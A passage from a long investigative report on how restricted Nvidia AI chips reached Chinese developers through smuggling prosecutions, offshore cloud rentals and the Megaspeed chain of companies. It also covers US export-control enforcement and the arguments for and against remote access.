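The complaint says that Nvidia and Super Micro alerted law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal. Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its checks working (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*), and in this instance they did. But Lenovo's compliance team accepted Hsu's word about a US customer, and orders kept coming at Super Micro even though its compliance team was suspicious.

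In the Texas case, a tip in May 2025 led agents to Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, where an undercover officer watched workers changing the labels. The next day, agents removed equipment worth more than $30 million. The owners thought it had been stolen, and a person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom, on condition that a team could inspect the goods first. Prosecutors say that Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, organised the team. The team opened the SANDKYAN boxes and compared the contents with photographs of the original Nvidia labels. The ransom then went to a government-controlled account, and agents were waiting when three lorries came for the chips. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

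The other prosecutions rely heavily on the participants' messages and payments. The Earthmade indictment cites bank records and e-mails. In the Super Micro case, investigators had surveillance footage of the sticker work and messages from encrypted apps about quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to mislead the compliance team. The customs and shipping papers were the weakest evidence of the real destination, because the smugglers filled them in themselves.

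Court cases give a skewed picture of smuggling because they cover only schemes that somebody noticed. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the informant in Texas had acted with no prospect of a reward. He supports a bill in Congress that would encourage others to come forward.

### How many chips get through

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings for *Covert Compute*. C4ADS (2026) found in the Chinese records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

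The trade data yielded 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million altogether, or $268,000 each. That is close to the price of one of Earthmade's servers, so a typical shipment may have been a single machine. (C4ADS also looked at who owns Megaspeed, a large importer in Singapore.)

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and considers its totals almost certainly too low. Prosecutors allege that servers worth 38 times as much as all 50 shipments went to China through Company-1 in a few weeks, which suggests the undercount is large. A search of trade data for Nvidia chips would also miss chips shipped as SANDKYAN "adapters". The method finds shippers who described their goods accurately, and who were probably less careful than the others.

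Estimates of the total are much larger and much less certain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the roughly $23,000 per chip that Hsu agreed with Lenovo, the median would come to about $3.2 billion. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, so neither confirms the other. Because the top of the 2024 range is more than ten times the bottom, the estimate mainly shows that smuggling happens on a commercial scale.

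Nvidia says smuggled chips are of little use. It told the Associated Press (*3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026) that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and told The Wire China that building data centres out of smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense. Large clusters do break down often, and an owner without spare parts or the manufacturer's help will lose computing time. But buyers in China were willing to wire Hsu more than $50 million despite the lack of support. Nvidia also lobbies against export restrictions and benefits commercially if smuggling looks futile.

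Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, thinks schemes like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the at least 100,000 chips that the most advanced models need, though research institutes and military users could do a lot with fewer. Hsu's orders came to about 7,000 chips. The Super Micro allegations involve larger quantities. If the $510 million bought even 1,000 eight-chip servers, that would be 8,000 chips in a few weeks, about four times as many as Alder rents.

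### From a shipment to a model

The charges and announcements in these cases do not identify any model trained on the chips. Prosecutors have little reason to look for one, because the export offence is complete when the goods leave for China without a licence and the exporter knows that they needed one. In the Texas case, prosecutors declined to speculate about what was being done with the chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

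Even a named buyer in China may not be the user. Fortune Global is a logistics company, so it was probably buying for at least one other customer. The universities in the C4ADS data are more likely to be the users, but a university can use a handful of chips for weather simulations, teaching or dozens of small models. Chips also last for years, so a server that arrived in Shenzhen in late 2024 could have had several tenants since then, and the invoice would not show which of them had trained a model on it.

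An investigator would need records from the place where the chips run to connect them to a model. Those records would have to show which job used which machines and who started it. For smuggled chips, they are mostly in China, with operators who have no reason to hand them over. The claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on smuggled chips depends on this connection and remains in dispute. Serial numbers would be of limited help, since prosecutors say Sun was able to move them from one machine to another with a hair dryer.

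## Renting through resellers and sub-tenants

The smuggling schemes depended on lies about where servers were going. A developer that rents chips abroad does not need to lie about this, because the servers stay in the Malaysian or Indonesian data hall listed in the shipping papers. Only data crosses the border, when the developer sends in training data and takes out the finished weights.

Renting is less convenient than owning because tenants may have to share capacity, work around the operator's schedule and accept limits on customising the systems, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* points out. Large Chinese developers have rented anyway. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models partly in Southeast Asia. The operators there kept legal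 control of the hardware, according to TechSpot. This mattered because US controls covered the transfer of chips, and a tenant never receives any.

### What each contract records

Up to seven contracts can separate the company that sells the chips from the engineers who train a model on them. Most real chains are shorter, because one company fills several roles. Contracts vary, but they usually contain something like this:

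| Contract | Identity facts it usually records | What drops out at the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller and server maker | Server maker's name, chip types and numbers, sometimes the intended buyer | The chip seller's own checks on that buyer |
| Server maker and chip owner | Owner's name, delivery address, declared end user, serial numbers | Declared end user, serial numbers |
| Chip owner and colocation landlord | Owner's name, rooms, power, people allowed into the building | Names of the people with physical access |
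| Chip owner and cloud operator | Operator's name, servers covered, rent | Who owns the chips and who financed them |
| Cloud operator and reseller | Reseller's registration and bank details, amount of capacity | The operator's name, if the reseller sells under its own brand |
| Reseller and tenant | Tenant's registration papers, contact person, stated purpose | Possibly all of it |
| Tenant and sub-tenant | Whatever the two choose to write down | Nothing follows |

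The early contracts identify machines and the late ones identify customers, but hardly any contract identifies both. In the invented chain, Dogwood's purchase papers list serial numbers, while Cedar's contract names Birch as the customer for 2,048 H100s for three months. To connect the two, an investigator needs Dogwood's internal record of which servers it assigned to Cedar's account. Resellers also have an ordinary commercial reason to withhold their customers' names, since a cloud operator that knows who the customers are can approach them directly.

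The September 2026 prospectus of Nscale, a British neocloud, does not name its largest customer, but a $105 million loan agreement among the supporting documents names Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. as the customer in a cloud contract. The loan finances 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway. Neither document mentions ByteDance. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times identified Spring as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary and the source of nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales. The newspaper also reported that the arrangement was legal.

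Investors had seen the parent's name much earlier, in an offering document that described a pending partnership with ByteDance in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). The lender, Macquarie, required monitoring of Spring's use of the chips and outside checks on ByteDance, as Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. A lender has good reason to ask who the customer really is, because the rent repays the loan, so its files may identify a tenant's parent even when the lease does not.

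### Open, related and concealed tenants

When Chinese customers rent computing power abroad, what the host knows about its tenant varies greatly, but press reports tend to treat all such renting as one practice.

Some tenants sign in their own names. The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies Nvidia-powered servers outside China. Before the November 2026 rule, the Chinese technology group Tencent signed a five-year lease with the US cloud provider Oracle for about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

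Other tenants rent through a foreign subsidiary, as ByteDance did with Spring. The host may not recognize the subsidiary's name, but it should be able to learn the parent's name by asking. Companies routinely set up local subsidiaries for tax, liability and licensing reasons, so using one is weak evidence of intent to hide.

A sponsor can stay hidden by renting through a tenant whose name leads to nobody, or to the wrong organisation. CBS News and C4ADS found that RiCloud AI, a US-based Nvidia partner with a Chinese parent, had agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to a company that CBS described as a small whisky importer in Taiwan. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* summarises the investigation. A whisky importer is unlikely to need 300 AI servers, so the company was probably acting for somebody else, but the lease alone does not show who.

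A host that refuses to name its customers to journalists may still know who they are. Such secrecy is normal in this business and isn't evidence that the tenant deceived the host.

### What the law allowed

BIS's old guidance left computing services unregulated. TechSpot reports that the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have treated leasing restricted computing power to Chinese customers as a violation. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

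In May 2025, BIS warned companies training models for Chinese developers. It also told suppliers to treat a cloud company's request for chips for such work as a red flag, according to Mondaq. The flag required the supplier to look more closely but did not ban commercial training. The rentals described below were therefore lawful on the usual reading at the time, but BIS now claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited such renting, which makes their legality less certain.

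### INF Tech and the Malaysian hard drives

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, to INF Tech, a Shanghai AI start-up. Nvidia had sold them to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. One-third of Aivres's parent is owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that BIS had put on the Entity List, but the listing did not cover Aivres because it is a US company. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which rented them to INF.

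ServerNews' *Китайская INF Tech обошла санкции США на доступ к ИИ-чипам NVIDIA Blackwell* places the Blackwell servers in a Jakarta data centre, and Indosat says that INF has no physical access to them. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* says the servers went on to China, but that seems to be a mistake.

This chain has many links but no known front company. Indosat bought the servers only after Aivres, the server maker, had helped it secure INF as a client, so both companies knew who the tenant would be before the sale. INF signed the rental contract. Export lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules. INF said it does no military research and follows US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said Chinese and American customers go through the same checks. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners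 before they receive its products. Aivres did not respond.

The tenant in Malaysia was more careful about the name it used. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown there from Beijing, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. They then took the model's parameters home. If each server held eight chips, as is common, they used about 2,400 chips.

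Reports differ on how much data they carried. MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers* gives 80 terabytes in total, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive, which is an ordinary size. No hard drive on sale in 2025 held 80 terabytes, which rules out reading the figure as 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes in total. Sending 80 terabytes over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 74 days, so carrying the drives in suitcases made sense even for a company with nothing to hide.

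The developer first tried to rent the servers through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, which attracted scrutiny. It then used a company registered in Malaysia, with Malaysian directors, which attracted less, although the servers, engineers and model were the same. Renting the servers was probably lawful, but giving the data centre a false answer about who was behind the tenant could have breached the lease or local fraud law. It is not publicly known whether the data centre asked, and the unnamed developer has given no public account. Staff who saw the engineers arrive from Beijing with 60 hard drives may well have guessed who was behind the tenant.

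### ByteDance's and Tencent's neoclouds

ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud raises a different question, which is when a tenant effectively becomes the buyer. Aolani dates from late 2023 and has a holding company in the Cayman Islands. It had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025 when, in 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported a plan for a far larger cluster of 500 racks with 36,000 B200 chips, supplied by Aivres and costing about $2.5 billion. Aolani said it then operated about $100 million worth of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that initial payments had gone through, but that it was unclear who was funding the expansion.

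Calling the deal a lease would be misleading if ByteDance had paid for the chips and could take them away. Aolani said its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. It also said that it follows all export rules. Nvidia said the rules are designed to allow clouds outside controlled countries. ByteDance was not on the Entity List, and exports to Malaysia did not normally need a licence at the time. Aolani (2026) announced a new "strategic compute collaboration" with Nvidia in September 2026. Two months later, after the US changed its rules, banks were reconsidering whether to finance the chips for ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

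Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing services, became one of Asia's larger neoclouds through a single customer, which the Financial Times identifies as Tencent. In July 2025 Datasection signed a $406 million contract and agreed to buy 5,000 B200s for a site near Osaka. An $800 million contract for a data centre in Sydney followed. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* reports that a Tokyo company, NowNaw, acts as the intermediary, and that Datasection may end the agreements if US rules change.

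The intermediary could have kept Tencent's name off Datasection's contracts, but Datasection probably knew who the customer was, since it described the customer as one of the world's largest cloud providers. When asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection says that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia approved its use of the chips, but this would not necessarily mean that either had approved Tencent as a tenant. Tencent said in November 2026 that its leasing complied with applicable laws, including export controls, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

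### Why BIS was still mapping these deals in August 2026

Newspapers had been describing such rentals for well over a year when BIS's enforcement arm started a review in August 2026 to find out which countries they ran through. It began two lists, one of countries with black markets that move chips into China and one of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. According to the Bloomberg report behind The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, the review started a few days after a White House official accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, of illegally obtaining Nvidia hardware and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American systems on benchmarks.

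BIS knew so little mainly because nobody had to report rentals to it. An application for an export licence describes the buyer and the intended use, but a rental needed no licence. An export filing identifies the company that receives a server, not the company that later rents it. Chip buyers rarely named their Chinese clients, and the clients avoided dealing with them directly even when the rules permitted the deal. Alibaba, for instance, dealt with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company.

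It was also unclear what BIS could do with the second list, because Congress had built the agency's powers around physical goods. As WilmerHale notes, BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted by November. The Commerce Department had meanwhile shelved its own draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

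Reporters were still uncovering large contracts after the law changed. On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale had undisclosed agreements worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including about 6,000 GB300 chips for Tencent in Indonesia. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* relays the report.

### The case for offshore renting and the case against

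Nvidia argues that sales to Asian clouds bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States, and that export controls have already handed the Chinese market to foreign competitors. Host countries also have a stake. Most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most from tighter rules, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*.

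Supporters can also argue that a chip in Jakarta is easier to inspect than one in Shenzhen, and that the United States can cut off a tenant but not an owner. Events in November 2026 support the second argument. Moonshot had reportedly agreed to pay about half the price of a $150 million Indonesian rental in advance, rather than the usual 15% or so, but abandoned the deal within days of the new rule, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Tencent's president said the training schedules for its next models would probably suffer, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Datasection is a less clear example because it blamed delayed data centres and contract penalties when it cut its annual revenue forecast by 89% that month, according to UDN's *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及*.

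One argument against allowing remote access is its scale. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that it supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, a figure cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The institute thought the share could reach about a third by the end of 2027. The leverage is also limited, because cutting off a tenant can stop its next training run, but the weights from the last one are already in China. BIS's need for a review in August 2026 suggests that the United States had made little use of the visibility that remote access gave it.

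Using the leverage also reduces it, because some Chinese developers will turn to Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek reportedly has for its next model, and others may hide their involvement better. Nvidia's distributors have reportedly told customers that they will not sell to any company that rents computing power to Chinese businesses, whatever the amount. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were already looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China. A company that would have signed in its own name in 2025 now has a reason to use local directors, as the developer with the suitcases did.

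## Megaspeed: one chain of companies examined layer by layer

Megaspeed International is a neocloud in Singapore that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. It has bought more of these chips than any other company in Southeast Asia, and its largest customer is reportedly Alibaba. Reporters and officials have examined its company filings, trade data and internal papers, so more is publicly known about this chain than about most offshore rentals.

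Megaspeed is accused of sending chips on to China, which would have broken US export law. It is also accused of letting Chinese companies use its chips remotely, which was lawful on the usual reading until November 2026. Evidence for one accusation can count against the other, because a server that Alibaba was using in Malaysia was not in China at the time.

### From a games company to Swiftdata

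Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese games group listed in Hong Kong. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* reports that the group sold it in March 2023 to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also named Huang Le, joined 7Road International's board on 6 March, and the company took the name Megaspeed the next day.

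The shares changed hands again that November, when Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old, bought them. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October 2023 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. Huang left Megaspeed's board the same month. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), described the buyer as a shell company owned by Tan. Four days after the sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

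On paper, Megaspeed had a Singaporean parent and a Singaporean owner, so it passed the US headquarters test. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS studied the ownership and concluded that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Such ties are weaker than a Chinese headquarters, and Nvidia's statement about shareholders doesn't establish who controls the company.

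Reporters have had trouble finding Tan. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, visited the address of another company he owns and found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the company. A relative told reporters in October 2025 that Tan had moved out of his registered home and was apparently in China, according to The Business Times' *与Nvidia有关联的Megaspeed公司所有者Swiftdata，其注册地址竟是一家室内设计公司*.

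In April 2026 Swiftdata registered an address that an interior design firm has occupied for more than four years, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. The firm's co-founder said he knew neither Swiftdata nor Megaspeed. The same person is company secretary to all three companies and could have reused the address, but it is still an unusual one for the parent of a company with billions of dollars in assets.

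The stronger evidence concerns Alice Huang's role after she left the board. She was Megaspeed's chief executive when US and Singaporean officials interviewed her in June 2025, 19 months after leaving the board, according to news reports of a US government statement. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. In February 2026, Singapore barred her from returning because she had given investigators inaccurate information about her role, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). A chief executive need not be a director, so the filings may have been correct, but anyone who relied on them would not have learned who was running the company.

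Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, and returned to the post 11 days later. US officials reportedly suspect her of spying for China, an accusation that Beijing calls a groundless smear and that Reuters could not verify.

### Speedmatrix and the server orders

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 units, according to the Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Bloomberg used. More than half of the units were Blackwell chips. The company held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. During 2024 its assets grew from $33 million to nearly $3 billion. Its liabilities also reached nearly $3 billion, so they funded almost all of the growth. Its auditors issued a clean opinion.

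Much of the buying went through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. On 1 December 2026 Reuters described 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totalling $13.3 billion. The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it is not a measure of sales. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether the companies obtained any US licences they needed.

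Speedmatrix's main supplier in these records is Aivres, the Inspur-linked server maker that supplied INF Tech's chips in Indonesia. The largest orders total about $2.5 billion. If each server held eight chips and each of the newest units was a rack of 72 chips, Speedmatrix ordered about 70,000 chips, or 34 times as many as Alder rents in the invented example. That is not far below the 100,000 that Heim thinks the most advanced models need, although Megaspeed may have spread the chips over several sites and customers.

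Neither Aivres nor Inspur answered Reuters' questions. Nvidia said it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Megaspeed did not comment on the records but has consistently said that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

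### Apex, Alibaba's company in Singapore

Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Alibaba subsidiaries lent Megaspeed money in June 2024, and Alibaba remains its largest customer, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Late in 2024, Apex had monthly service agreements worth about $14 million to $16 million each. Reuters reported that Apex later paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

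Some of the entries in the internal records become more informative when divided by the number of machines:

| Entry | Amount | Machines | Amount per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex's refundable deposit, March 2025 | $2.12 billion | 615 "computing modules" | $3.45 million |
| A second deposit by Apex, March 2025 | $1.52 billion | 440 Blackwell systems | $3.45 million |
| Speedmatrix's order from Aivres, July 2025 | $804 million | 249 GB300 Blackwell modules | $3.23 million |
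| Agreement with Apex | $445 million | 2,248 "computing modules" | $198,000 |
| Speedmatrix's order from Aivres | $547 million | 2,248 H200 servers | $243,000 |

Apex deposited about as much per machine as Speedmatrix paid for new Blackwell hardware. If the machines were comparable, Apex put up roughly the full purchase price before using them. The number 2,248 appears in both an agreement with Apex and an order for H200 servers, which suggests that Speedmatrix bought those servers to fill that agreement. Reuters does not make this connection, and the match could be a coincidence, though that is unlikely with such a specific number.

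The deposits bear on whether this was a rental or a purchase on Alibaba's behalf. The agreements are for computing power, and Apex would use machines that Megaspeed owned and kept overseas. Nvidia has said that export rules authorised Megaspeed's cloud services. But AsiaOne notes that US rules from 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese firms. If Alibaba chose the quantity and advanced the money, prosecutors could argue that Speedmatrix was buying for Alibaba. Megaspeed could answer that landlords of all kinds ask for large deposits when they build for a single tenant.

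The records name Apex as the customer, but they do not disclose who used the computing power or whether anyone in China accessed it remotely. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, in The Business Times, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Such an arrangement could have given Alibaba remote access. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about the records. In a statement quoted in Fakti.bg's *Reuters*, it denied that Apex ever diverted restricted chips, but that denial concerns shipping, not remote use.

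### The landlords

The Johor data centre belongs to YTL, a Malaysian group. A May 2025 entry in the internal records puts Megaspeed's agreement with YTL DC South at $897 million for 96 megawatts over seven years, with a bank guarantee of $300 million. Other entries include leases worth $122 million with Bridge Data Centres, owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital, and $66 million with GDS, a Chinese operator. DayOne, the former international arm of GDS, rented 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, so the GDS lease may be one of DayOne's.

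YTL Power said on 20 November 2026 that reports of its data centres helping to transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers were "completely untrue". It said it had supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity in compliance with Malaysian law and US trade controls. Those are the services a colocation provider supplies. But YTL's denial would be true if the chips never left Johor, even if Alibaba's engineers used them every day. It also leaves open whether YTL knew who Speedmatrix's customer was.

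DayOne did not respond when Bloomberg asked for comment, and Bridge does not seem to have said publicly what it knew. A landlord can measure a tenant's power use without learning who is logged in. American banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian facility tightened the wording of their loan documents after the US began investigating Megaspeed.

### The inquiries

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. It disclosed this two years later, in a joint statement with the Justice Department covered in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June.

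That same month, agents from BIS and Singaporean law enforcement carried out an end-use check, an inspection to establish whether goods are being used as the buyer declared. According to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026), the check took place at Megaspeed's office, an unlikely place to find thousands of servers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. US inspectors also went to Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia and found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in their boxes, according to a photo caption in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). At that point, those chips had not gone to China, and no customer was renting them.

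In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to examine Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership" (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). He described 7Road as a Chinese government-owned cloud company, but other accounts describe it as a games group. Singapore's police confirmed soon afterwards that they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law, without saying which laws. They had already interviewed Alice Huang in June.

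Nvidia reported in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion and that several inspections had accounted for all the chips. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's imports did not match the data-centre infrastructure it could identify. Chips still in boxes or chips that had left the country would each explain some of that difference.

The "no sell" listing seems to have stopped very little. Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, from other companies or Nvidia itself, according to a New York Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. If so, the department allowed deliveries to a company it was investigating. Speedmatrix's $804 million order from Aivres also dates from July 2025, the month after the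 listing. A chip maker's own list has limited effect when the customer can buy the same chips from a server manufacturer.

Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at US request and found "unused racks, no Nvidia GPUs", according to a headline published alongside Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. The internal records list a project with Apex for 625 systems in Indonesia, worth about $340 million. The police may have searched the wrong building, or the systems may never have arrived.

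Events moved faster in November 2026:

- Singapore said on 12 November that servers containing Nvidia chips had passed through the city on their way to Malaysia, and that it suspected their delivery elsewhere, contrary to the export declarations.
- Malaysia announced the next day that it was checking whether Speedmatrix had re-exported chips. Speedmatrix could bring them in without a permit, but since July 2025 anyone sending high-performance US chips out of Malaysia has needed one. The trade ministry added that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing.
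- Megaspeed said it had begun an internal investigation. The two US departments then published their joint statement, which promised to pursue any criminal conduct that "may have occurred".
- On 23 November BIS put seven companies on the Entity List, among them Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex.

BIS will review licence applications for all seven with a presumption of denial. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion took place. The listing is therefore an official judgment about risk, made without a trial, and does not establish that either accusation is true. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake.

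Bridge had already removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities in February 2026. DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, the day after the listing, and told them it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, the same period that a new US rule gives operators to obtain a licence. DayOne also had a commercial reason to do so, because investors were unlikely to support its planned US share sale while it still had links to Megaspeed. Malaysia's investment authority meanwhile prepared to advise every data-centre operator in the country against hosting the listed companies.

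When Bloomberg reported DayOne's decision on 3 December, none of the governments had announced charges against Megaspeed. On 24 November, Singapore's prime minister said his government was still seeking information from the United States, according to The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes*.

### The racks in Shanghai

The best evidence that restricted chips reached China comes from companies that used them as collateral for loans. In November 2026, Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 rack containing 72 Blackwell chips for a loan of 96 million yuan. The bank's filing listed the rack's serial number and its location, the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the rack, according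 to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. On 30 November it said it had traced servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a shipment it sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It did not know how they had reached China and would not say whether the customer was Megaspeed. Gigabyte's sales records presumably contain the customer's name, which could considerably strengthen the case against Megaspeed or point to somebody else.

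Several other connections make the question reasonable. Shanghai Shuoyao has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed, which it calls "ordinary commercial cooperation". In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the Yangtze River Delta Project as a picture of its largest data centre, without naming the country. Shanghai Kezhan, another company with Nvidia servers at the site, belongs partly to 7Road and mostly to a Tokyo firm that the Chinese business magazine Caixin says Alice Huang controls.

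In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs papers listed the goods as "storage chassis", but under the product code for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, far more than an empty chassis would. The price is close to the roughly $243,000 that Speedmatrix recorded for each H200 server, but other buyers paid similar prices, and the available trade data don't identify Speedmatrix as the sender. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site.

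Reuters found a larger quantity of equipment in a Chinese central-bank credit registry. Mint's *Who is behind China's $270 million AI server network?* reports that companies connected to Alice Huang's family and associates had used up to 764 servers and computing modules, worth about $270 million, to secure financing. One deal involved 128 eight-chip servers valued at up to $450,000 each. The registry entries do not show whether the US had banned the chips from China, or how and when they entered the country. Tencent, whose name appeared in early plans for the Shanghai site, told Reuters that it never owned or operated the data centre and has never dealt with Megaspeed, according to HeadTopics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

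Alice Huang's Hong Kong company, VFO, also traded with Megaspeed. Most of the trade records show VFO selling networking equipment and components to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, but 13 entries show VFO buying equipment from it. The chip restrictions treat Hong Kong as part of China, but nothing reported about those 13 entries shows that the equipment included restricted chips.

### What the filings revealed that the cloud contracts did not

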